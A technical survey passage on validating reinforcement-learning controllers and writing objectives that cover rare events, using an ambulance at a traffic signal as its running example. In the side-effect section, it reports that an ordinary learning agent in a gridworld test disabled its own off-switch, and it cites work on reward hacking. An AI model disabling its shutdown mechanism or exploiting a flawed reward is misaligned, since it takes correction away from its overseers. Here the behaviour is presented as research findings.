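Finding a failure doesn't show how often it would happen on the road. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, estimated crash rates in simulated traffic. Most of the surrounding vehicles drive as recorded human drivers do, but occasionally the one best placed to cause a crash makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network is trained to set the probability of that move at each moment. Importance weighting then corrects the estimated crash rate for the added dangerous moves.

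Crashes were too rare for ordinary RL to train the hostile traffic, so Feng and colleagues discarded the harmless time steps and joined the critical ones together. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of all time steps. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

They then estimated crash rates in simulation and on two test tracks. On the tracks, a real car running open-source driving software reacted to virtual traffic. The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 percent.

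| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

The speed-up was roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times in simulation and more than 100,000 times on the tracks. On the short simulated highway, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, and the corrected crash rates agreed with the rate from those tests. Without that check, an estimate from a few thousand staged encounters would depend entirely on the correction.

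However, the tests covered only part of what can happen on a road. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides driving scenarios into six layers: road shape, signs and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and other conditions, and digital information. Their tests mainly varied the road shape and the moving objects. The faults behind Waymo's recalls in spring 2026 involved lanes closed for construction, which are temporary changes, and floods, which fall under weather and other conditions, so the tests would have found neither fault.

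### Newer generators and language models

Recent work mostly extends these methods. Katz and colleagues report that researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models. Adaptive stress testing returns the most likely failure, but a tester may want to know the full range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to produce sensor errors that lead to collisions. The test involved one junction and one other vehicle. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) speeds up such a model enough to run while the car is driving. A planner that took the predicted failures into account failed significantly less often than a standard car-following controller.

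Language models can now write test scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn the written summary and diagram of a real crash into a formal description that a simulator can run. It warns that language models may add details that were not in the crash report. *AnchorDrive* (2026) uses a language model to simulate a dangerous encounter and a diffusion model to regenerate the vehicles' paths.

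In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a description of a dangerous situation into a logical formula, which a program checks before a diffusion model generates the traffic. The system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that public driving data could express. A driving planner trained on the scenarios failed less often in critical situations. The size of the improvement depended on how the formula defined danger, specifically the clause that set the required time gap between vehicles, and not on the generator.

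### A search finds only what it counts as failure

If a tester takes the definition of failure from the written reward, the search will miss the events that the reward leaves out. Suppose the tester defines failure at the junction as an average wait of more than 60 seconds. The search will look for traffic jams and never report a held ambulance. It may even steer away from such cases, because letting twelve cars go ahead of the ambulance lowers the average wait and so increases the miss distance.

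The results above don't answer this objection, because none of the experiments looked for an event that the designers had forgotten. Uesato and colleagues tested a car and a humanoid whose training rewards already covered crashing and falling. ACAS X has a large penalty for the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues looked for. Feng and colleagues counted crashes, which every developer of a driving system already tries to prevent. They defined a crash as contact with an object, so their test would miss a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it.

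A search can also miss failures because the simulator leaves out the events that cause them. Uesato and colleagues limited their search to starting conditions from the range the controller had trained on. If that range contains no ambulances, the search won't find failures involving them, even with the right definition of failure.

In adaptive stress testing, the tester can define a failure as any event the simulator can measure. "An ambulance waits more than 60 seconds" is no harder to write than "the average wait exceeds 60 seconds". But someone has to think of the event first, and there are several places besides the reward function to look for ideas.

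### Where else to get a definition of failure

People who didn't design the reward can write safety rules that define failure, based on traffic law or the emergency services' requirements. For example, the CARLA benchmark has a penalty for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. The rules should describe outcomes, not whether the system did what its designers intended. According to Katz and colleagues, the collision-avoidance system TCAS performed as intended when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. Testing TCAS against its own specification would therefore have found nothing wrong.

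For some rules, formal verification can replace the search with a proof that covers every input. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that a neural-network version of the ACAS X table always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. The proof holds only under its assumptions and for the rule someone wrote. People who write rules separately can still forget the same event, especially if they know the junction from the same traffic data.

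**Incident reports** can reveal events that nobody on the design team imagined. ACAS X's developers replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, and both systems broadcast a record whenever they advise a pilot to manoeuvre. But a report may not exist until someone has been harmed, and the reporting system may have gaps. An automatic record triggered by an alert doesn't cover cases in which the system should have issued an alert but didn't. Crash reports also leave out delayed ambulances. A city could find those delays by matching ambulance location records with the signal logs, even if the controller can't recognise an ambulance.

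**Human review of odd runs.** An expert may recognise a failure that no rule describes. For ACAS X, Kochenderfer and colleagues had experts examine unusual simulated encounters, particularly those in which the advice reversed direction or required aircraft to cross in altitude. But someone or something must first select the runs, and software that measures only queues and speeds would not flag a delayed ambulance as unusual. If one decision in 100,000 involved an ambulance, a reviewer who watched 1,000 decisions picked at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. The reviewer would also need video or data on vehicle types to recognise it.

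Software can measure how far a new observation lies from the training data and raise an alarm when the distance is large. Nobody has to name the event in advance, so this is the most direct way to deal with an incomplete list of rare events. Uesato and colleagues built something similar into their humanoid tests, where the predictor gave a higher chance of failure to starting positions unlike those in its training data. They used this only to choose tests, so their results don't show how well such an alarm would work during operation.

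An alarm of this kind can detect only differences that reach its sensors, and the policy's forty numbers don't distinguish an ambulance from a van. A camera would, but it would also pick up street festivals, snow and new bus liveries, most of which need no special response. People learn to ignore real alarms when false ones are frequent. This is a familiar problem in aviation, where in some situations more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures that pose no risk of collision. The alarm also misses familiar events that the controller handles badly. If ambulances drove through the training simulation every day but the reward had no term for them, the controller would hold the next one at a red light and the alarm wouldn't go off.

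## Putting the event into the objective: weights, constraints, priorities and risk measures

Once an incident report or a failure search has found a case where the controller holds up an ambulance, the designer has to decide how the objective should count it. The simplest repair is to add a weighted reward term. The necessary weight depends on whether the controller can observe the ambulance before it has to act.

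### When rarity changes the best decision

Suppose an ambulance is present in a share $p$ of decisions and a detector reports it. The controller can then choose one action, $a$, for ordinary traffic and another, $b$, for ambulances. If $K_{\text{ord}}$ and $K_{\text{amb}}$ are the costs that follow, the average cost is

$$(1-p)\,K_{\text{ord}}(a) + p\,K_{\text{amb}}(b)$$

The choice of $b$ affects only the second part, where $p$ multiplies every option equally. The best $b$ is therefore the one with the lowest $K_{\text{amb}}$, whether ambulances make up one decision in ten or one in a million. In the earlier example, sending the ambulance ahead of twelve cars cost the other drivers 60 vehicle-seconds, so any harm above 60 is enough to make release the best action. (Training may still miss it, because a rare event supplies few examples.)

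A precaution has to be in place before anyone knows whether an ambulance is coming. Suppose that keeping a lane clear costs $c$ at every decision and prevents a harm $H$ whenever an ambulance arrives. Caution is better on average only if

$$pH > c, \quad\text{or}\quad H > \frac{c}{p}$$

If a precaution reduces the reward by 1 each time and the event has a probability of one in 100,000, the designer must set the penalty for the harm above 100,000 for the controller to favor the precaution. If the precaution works only half the time, the penalty must exceed 200,000.

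That figure is a threshold and may be far above the true harm. If delaying an ambulance is really as bad as 5,000 vehicle-seconds of ordinary waiting, then keeping the lane clear all day is a mistake. A designer who raises the weight to 100,000 anyway, to make the controller cautious, also changes how it behaves when an ambulance is at the stop line. The controller would then delay other drivers by up to nearly 28 hours combined to avoid delaying that ambulance.

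Advance warning usually works better than a huge weight. If a message from the ambulance control room raises the probability of an ambulance arriving to one in five for the next few decisions, any harm above 5 justifies clearing the lane then, and the controller can skip the precaution for the rest of the day.

The signal controller *SIGMA* provides some evidence that an explicit reward term for emergencies works. Removing that term made the controller substantially less responsive to emergency vehicles, while removing other terms made traffic worse overall. Changing the weights shifted the balance between emergency response, queues, fairness of waiting times and how the lights changed, much as changing the requested return did in the experiments on emergency trips.

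Knox and colleagues mention that multi-objective RL can postpone the choice of weights by learning a set of policies first and selecting one later. This suits costs that change often, such as the price of fuel. But the method covers only the quantities that the designer has listed, so an event that nobody thought of can't be given a weight, even after training.

### Limits in place of weights

Some harms are hard to price. Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking traffic law, where the penalties include fines, lost time and possibly prison, with no obvious conversion between them. Constrained RL lets the designer state a limit instead. The controller maximises its expected return, $J_R$, while keeping its expected cost, $J_C$, at or below a limit $d$:

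$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Many algorithms solve this by turning the limit back into a weight, the multiplier $\lambda$, which they adjust during training. The combined objective is called the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits the average power that a vehicle draws, gives a typical update rule. After each batch of experience with average cost $\hat J_C$,

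$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d),\ \lambda_{\min},\ \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and "clip" keeps the result within a fixed range.

Suppose the limit on an ambulance's average wait is 15 seconds, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. If ambulances wait 45 seconds on average in the first batch, $\lambda$ rises to 3. If they wait 35 seconds in the next, it rises to 5. If the average then falls to 15 seconds, $\lambda$ stays at 5. The algorithm has found this weight without the designer having to guess it.

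Rare events can disrupt this process. If a batch contains no ambulance and the software records its cost as 0, the cost appears to be below the limit and $\lambda$ falls by 1.5. Four such batches in a row bring it back to 0. The designer can avoid this by updating $\lambda$ only from batches that contain ambulances, or by making ambulances common in training.

In *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, Satheesh and Powell (2025) tested a learned multiplier on simulated signals, using traffic data from Hangzhou, Jinan and New York. They set three limits: how long a light may stay green, how many times in a row the controller may skip a phase, and how many times in a row it may skip an individual light. They added a network that predicts the constraint cost, which steadies the changes in $\lambda$. The three algorithms they compared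 with this method used a fixed penalty weight.

With one limit at a time, the algorithm with the learned multiplier earned 10 to 13 percent more reward on average than each of the others, and in nearly every case it also violated the limit less often. With all three limits at once, its reward advantage fell to between 0.2 and 6.4 percent, and one of the other algorithms had slightly better throughput and delay but violated the limits more.

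None of the limits concerns ambulances, which Satheesh and Powell mention only as a vehicle type to add in future work. Limits like these could still help an ambulance that nobody had planned for. If a green lasts at most 30 seconds and the controller never skips a light more than three times in a row, every approach, including the ambulance's, gets a green within about two minutes. Two minutes is a long wait in an emergency, and the algorithm doesn't guarantee that maximum because it limits only the average number of violations.

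A policy can also meet a limit on an average and still have a disastrous outcome in some cases. If nine ambulances wait 5 seconds and the tenth waits 105, the average is 15 and the policy meets the limit. The multiplier is adjusted using only the average, so this policy affects it in the same way as one that makes every ambulance wait 15 seconds. When the limit applies to the average cost of a run, a rarer event can have a higher cost without breaking the limit. If the limit is 25 and all other runs have zero cost, an event that happens once in 1,000 runs could have a cost of 25,000.

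*BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on average cost but adds a penalty where separately trained estimates of that cost differ, since rare events leave some estimates with little data. This may make a controller more careful in unfamiliar situations. But the estimates are all of the recorded cost, so if it omits ambulances, they can all be similar and still be wrong.

### Averaging over the worst runs

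Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, replaces the average over all runs with the average over the worst ones. For a cost $C$ and a share $\alpha$ of the runs,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of runs does not exceed. In practice, a tester sorts the runs by cost and averages the top few.

Suppose a risky policy has a loss of 10 in 999 of 1,000 runs and a loss of 1,000 in the other, while a steady policy always has a loss of 12. The worst 1 percent is ten runs. For the risky policy, these are the disaster and nine ordinary runs, with an average loss of (1,000 + 90)/10 = 109.

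| Policy | Average of all runs | Average of the worst 1 percent | Worst 1 percent if the disaster is recorded as costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10.99 | 109 | 10 |
| Steady | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The risky policy is better on the overall average and far worse on CVaR. But if the cost function records the disaster as an ordinary run, the risky policy has a cost of 10 on every run and scores better on both measures. Averaging over a smaller share of the worst runs makes no difference, because the disaster is no longer recorded as one of them. CVaR changes how much weight the recorded costs get, but it can't correct an incorrect one.

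Published benchmarks don't test for this. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses five problems in which the action with the best average differs from the one with the best CVaR. In one, the faster routes through a road network carry a small risk of an event with an extreme penalty, such as a crash. The planner can avoid the crash because someone has already assigned it that penalty.

The share $\alpha$ also has to suit how rare the event is. If the disaster happens once in 100,000 runs, the worst 1 percent of the risky policy's runs have an average cost of only 10.99, and the risky policy looks better again. Averaging the worst 0.1 percent instead gives 19.9, which correctly makes the risky policy look worse, but then only one run in a batch of 1,000 is used in the estimate.

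In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), Pérez Mendoza and Godin deal with this shortage by using moderately bad outcomes to estimate the extreme ones. They choose a threshold, fit a standard curve for extreme values to all the losses above it, and use the curve to estimate the far tail. They used this method to train neural networks to protect a financial position against rare market shocks. In normal conditions, the networks behaved much like those trained on ordinary CVaR, but they lost less in extreme scenarios.

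The method relies on the worst losses following the same pattern as the merely bad ones. That is reasonable for market falls or traffic jams, where the extreme case is a larger version of a familiar one. But the harm from holding up an ambulance differs in kind from that of ordinary delays, so a curve fitted to ordinary delays would not predict it.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how well a limit on average cost controls the worst runs. They trained five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with hazards and a cost limit of 25, then tested each policy for 100 runs. Across three tasks, the worst tenth of runs had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average. In the clearest case of an average hiding the tail, a policy had an average cost of 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of runs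 averaged 139.

They then tried four stricter approaches, including a multiplier based on the worst recent runs and a network that predicts the whole distribution of costs. On one of these tasks, none of the settings they measured brought the worst tenth of runs under the cost limit. As the penalties grew, the robot stopped attempting the task and its return fell towards zero, yet the cost of the worst tenth stayed above 130.

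Robots running under a speed limit were easier to control. A method that penalised predicted CVaR kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run for three of the four robots, and in four of five training runs for the fourth. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced CVaR with the plain average, the method still passed on both robots they tested, so the risk measure was not essential there. They suggest that control of the tail depends on whether a policy can often produce runs that are both safe and productive. They caution that every success came from running and every failure from navigation, so other differences between the tasks may explain the result.

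Traffic signals may be closer to the running robots in this respect. In the SignalClaw experiments, preemption almost eliminated ambulance delay with little disruption to other traffic, so a run could clearly be both safe and productive.

CVaR might help with an event that nobody listed, if the designer applied it to individual vehicles' waits instead of whole runs. The deep Q-network in those experiments made ambulances wait far longer than the average vehicle, which would probably have put many of them among the worst waits. A penalty on the worst 1 percent of waits would then have pushed the controller to let them through sooner, even without identifying them as ambulances. It would not help an ambulance whose wait was dangerous for the patient but too short to rank among the worst 1 percent.

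### Putting one objective strictly first

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by ranking the objectives. Under a lexicographic order, the controller compares its options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, even an infinitesimal gain on the first objective outweighs a large gain on the second. If ambulance delay ranks first and ordinary waiting second, the controller picks the option that delays the ambulance least, whether twelve or forty cars are on the other road.

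Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a more flexible version for the self-driving company nuTonomy. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), each rule $r$ gives a possible course of events a score for how badly it breaks that rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

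$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

A car may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. For instance, it may cross a double white line to avoid hitting something, because the collision rule ranks higher.

The ranking of rules can affect which vehicle a car hits. In one simulation by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When a rule against collisions that were the car's fault ranked above the rule against other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving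 the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, rather than engineers, should settle such priorities.

Adding a forgotten event to a rulebook can reverse decisions that engineers have already tested. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is certain to preserve the existing order only if it goes at the bottom, but a rule for ambulances belongs near the top. The company's production software used about 15 rules in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

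A strict priority order works well when the controller can observe the ambulance. When the controller has to anticipate the ambulance, a strict order is equivalent to making $H$ infinite, so $pH$ exceeds $c$ however small $p$ is. A controller that puts expected ambulance delay strictly first would keep a lane clear all day for an ambulance that arrives once in 100,000 decisions.

The same thing can happen on the road. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026; not the 2025 paper of the same title) warns that a car under strict priorities may stay still because doing so gives it slightly more clearance. Errors in the learned values make this more likely, since a meaningless difference on the top objective can override a real difference on a lower one.

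They therefore treat small differences as ties. Their controller estimates a separate distribution of returns for each of five objectives, in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. At each level it discards clearly worse actions and passes the rest to the next. They trained it in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights, and compared it with a controller trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives. The table gives collision and success rates as percentages of trials.

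| Controller | Half of maximum traffic: collision / success | Maximum traffic: collision / success |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8 / 73.7 | 53.8 / 43.4 |
| Ordered, comparing CVaR, tolerance 0.4 | 44.8 / 51.8 | 73.8 / 22.4 |
| Ordered, comparing whole distributions, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7 / 76.3 | 51.2 / 45.5 |
| Ordered, comparing whole distributions, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5 / 81.6 | 35.3 / 63.7 |

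With a tolerance of 0.4, the ordered controller was barely better than the weighted sum. Most of the gain came from tightening the tolerance, not from the ordering itself. Comparing actions by CVaR was worse than using weights. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to reducing each distribution to one number, which makes the comparison more sensitive to noise. The best controller still crashed in more than a third of trials in heavy traffic, so these results are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging whether they are ready for the road.

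A precaution against something that happens once in 100,000 decisions changes the expected return very little, so the change may also fall within a tolerance wide enough to get the car moving and be treated as a tie. None of the five objectives covers emergency vehicles, so the ranking gives them no priority.

A large enough weight can sometimes reproduce a strict order of priorities. If ordinary waiting is always between 0 and 9,999 vehicle-seconds and the software measures ambulance delay in whole seconds, a weight of 10,000 ensures that one second of ambulance delay outweighs any amount of ordinary waiting. If the software measures delay in thousandths of a second, the smallest difference adds only 10 vehicle-seconds to the total, and ordinary waiting can outweigh it. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) use the same principle in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal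 Temporal Logic*. They round each objective to a limited number of steps and pack the results into the digits of one binary number, with the most important objective first, so that a standard solver can find the best plan.

### Traffic rules as formulas

A weighted sum has no natural way to say that a light must turn green within a minute and stay green until the ambulance has passed. Temporal logic can express such rules exactly. Its main operators are "always" ($\mathbf{G}$), "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$), "until" and "next". For example,

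$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{ambulance waiting} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,12]}\ \text{green for the ambulance}\big)$$

means that whenever an ambulance is waiting, its light turns green within 12 decisions, or one minute. Without the time limit, a green light an hour later would satisfy the formula. A run with no ambulance satisfies it automatically, so a test on ordinary traffic would report perfect compliance.

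Training a controller or planning a route requires a measure of how close a run came to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic provides one, called *robustness*. For the rule that an ambulance's wait, $w$, must never exceed 60 seconds, the usual score is the lowest value of $60 - w$ during the run, so a longest wait of 45 seconds scores 15 and one of 75 seconds scores −15. Halder and colleagues note that controllers trained on such scores usually lack formal guarantees, so a designer who needs certainty would also have to enforce the rule outside the policy, for instance with a shield.

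Their own planner searches for the route that least violates a ranked set of formulas. In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so the car can't make progress without leaving it. Crossing the line and never returning would make the most progress, but a higher-ranked formula requires the car to return eventually. The best route therefore crosses the line, passes the vehicle and moves back. A penalty for each second spent out of lane could produce the same route, but only with a suitable weight.

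Formulas can cover events the designer never thought of, because other people have already written many of the rules. For example, traffic codes require drivers to yield to emergency vehicles. Translating an entire code into formulas would include that duty even if the engineer had not thought of it.

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used four language models to translate Virginia's driving laws, whose entries average 273 words, into logical formulas. The four models' formulas all had the same meaning for only a quarter of the entries. The system converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects a sequence of events, and finds sequences on which the formulas differ. Language models then judge those sequences against the text of the law and revise the formulas. For 89 of the 106 laws that the researchers reviewed, the final formulas met a necessary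 but not sufficient condition for correctness.

Each translation can use only propositions, such as "the car is off the road", from a library that someone supplies. If the library has no proposition for an approaching emergency vehicle, the software can't express the duty to yield to one. An engineer who checks which laws the library can't express will find the omission. But if the software writes the nearest formula it can instead, the resulting rule omits the emergency vehicle and still looks complete.

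## Treating the written reward as incomplete

Weights, limits and rankings all require someone to identify the critical event in advance, such as the arrival of an ambulance. Other methods assume that the written reward has gaps nobody has found. Some treat it as partial evidence of what the designers wanted. Others penalise the agent for disturbing its surroundings more than the task requires. Still others train the agent on the moments when a person took over.

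### The reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and the robot may drive into it. Her training maps contain no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would produce the same behaviour on them as one that ignores it. The reward she wrote is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

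Marklund and colleagues call a similar gap *specification uncertainty*. People could in principle write down their preferences in full, but with almost no time to do so, they don't know which specification would be right.

In inverse reward design, the reward for a run $\xi$ is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ counts features, such as squares of grass crossed, and $w$ holds their weights. The designer wants $w^*$ but writes $\tilde w$ after considering a training environment $\tilde M$. The model gives the probability of her writing $\tilde w$ as

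$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\,\big]\Big)$$

The better the resulting behaviour is by her real objective, in training, the likelier she is to write that reward. A high $\beta$ means that she rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

$$P(w^*=w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

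Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count that the written reward produces in training, $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, and $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about the weights. Without lava in training, the lava count is zero whatever reward she writes, so the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z$. If the robot's prior beliefs about the weights were independent, it is now more certain about the grass and dirt weights but exactly as uncertain about the lava weight as before.

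This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot maximises its average expected reward, because that is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of possible weights $w_i$ from the distribution and score every step by the least favourable one:

$$\text{score of a route}=\sum_{t}\,\min_i\,\big(w_i\cdot\phi_t\big)$$

Here $\phi_t$ counts the features at step $t$, and the robot takes the route with the highest score. If the sampled lava weights range from −10 to 10, every lava square counts as −10, so the robot goes around the lava.

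*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers rewards from demonstrations, gives a small example in which a tile of unknown reward lies on the shortest route to a goal. Crossing the tile is worth 8.0 on average, and going round it is worth 5.2. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, and the agent goes round.

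### Lava on the test map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the easy version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In the hard version, it had only 50 noisy readings per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted the designer's reward to sample readings from three terrains, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Because the samples included no lava, the fitted reward gave lava an arbitrary value.

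A robot using inverse reward design with the cautious planner entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It did about as well on the raw readings as in the easy version. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Even in the hard version, lava produced different readings from the other terrains, but at the junction an ambulance and a van can produce the same forty numbers. When they do, no inference about the reward can tell them apart. The method also needs a range of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward. It avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

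### Cautious compared with what?

Suppose the controller has an ambulance detector but was trained without ambulances. Twelve cars have a green light on the north-south road, and an ambulance waits on the east-west road. The controller assigns equal probability to the ambulance counting as one car or as 20. Over the next five seconds, holding the ambulance adds either 5 or 100 vehicle-seconds of weighted delay, and releasing it adds 60 by stopping the 12 cars. Holding adds 52.5 on average, so a controller that minimises the average delay holds the ambulance. A controller that minimises the worst-case delay releases it, because 60 is less than 100.

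Caution gives the right answer here only because of the reference point the example uses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a risk-averse planner needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change its choice without changing the underlying preferences. The table shows the worst-case reward for each action under three reference points.

| Reference point | Hold the ambulance | Release it | Choice |
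|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting at all | −100 | −60 | Release |
| Keeping the current green | 0 | −55 | Hold |
| Switching to the ambulance's road | −40 | 0 | Release |

If the reference is to keep the current green, the controller changes the light only when doing so is better under every weight in its set of possibilities. It keeps the ambulance waiting because, under one of those weights, the ambulance counts as only one car.

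Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the starting state, which makes a robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. The average feature count from training worked best in their tests. At the junction, that average includes no ambulance delay, so the controller would release the ambulance, as in the first row. But if the designer had recorded the number of ambulances let through instead of the seconds they waited, the worst case would be that letting one through is worth nothing, and the controller would hold it. Cautious planning can work without a weight for the ambulance, but the designer must still choose the features and the reference point, which is hard to do well without thinking of ambulances.

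### Asking about the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that an important use of their method would be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one distribution. An environment with an ambulance would help settle how much weight the reward gives the ambulance, but someone would have to think to include one.

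Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup past a laptop by watching a person do it. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their model gives each feature a weight $\theta_i$ for how much it matters and a number $\beta_i$ for how consistently the demonstrations reflect it:

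$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a demonstration. When $\beta_i$ is near zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits the data equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, and asks for new demonstrations that attend to them. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted questions recovered the person's reward better than random questions or passive data collection. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on the same way of detecting gaps but learns from people's preferences, so they don't have to keep demonstrating the task.

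This test would probably miss an ambulance that never appeared in the demonstrations. Ambulance delay would be zero every time, and a feature that never varies looks like one the person controlled perfectly. The robot also needs a list of candidate features, which Merker and colleagues narrow down with a language model. A language model might well suggest ambulances for a traffic signal, but they didn't test that.

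*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when several value networks disagree about it or when people rate it inconsistently. It assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. An omission can break that assumption because value networks, like separately trained cost estimates, can agree and still be wrong.

### Penalties for side effects

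Side-effect penalties discourage a robot from breaking the vase in its path without needing a list of fragile objects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. A broken vase, for instance, affects every goal that involves the vase. The penalty compares each action $a$ in state $s$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

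$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the written reward, $Q_i$ is the return the agent could still earn on an auxiliary goal $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and breaking the vase lowers one of them to 4. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2, so breaking the vase for a shortcut that gains less than 0.2 lowers the robot's total reward.

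The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with 30 random goals, and in one experiment five goals were enough. A version that planned with a perfect model got the best result in all five worlds. Unlike an ordinary learner, it did not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. A version that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test.

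In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die on a large grid. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured damage to green cells, which did not affect the reward. They used a single auxiliary goal. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

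| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving. In 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* still described such measures as limited to relatively simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the full state.

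### When doing nothing is the harm

Doing nothing protects the vase but not the ambulance. If "nothing" means keeping the current green, holding the ambulance carries no penalty, because the penalty is measured against that same action, while releasing the ambulance may carry one. So if the written reward favours holding on a given decision, no value of $\lambda$ can reverse the choice, and a larger value can only widen the gap.

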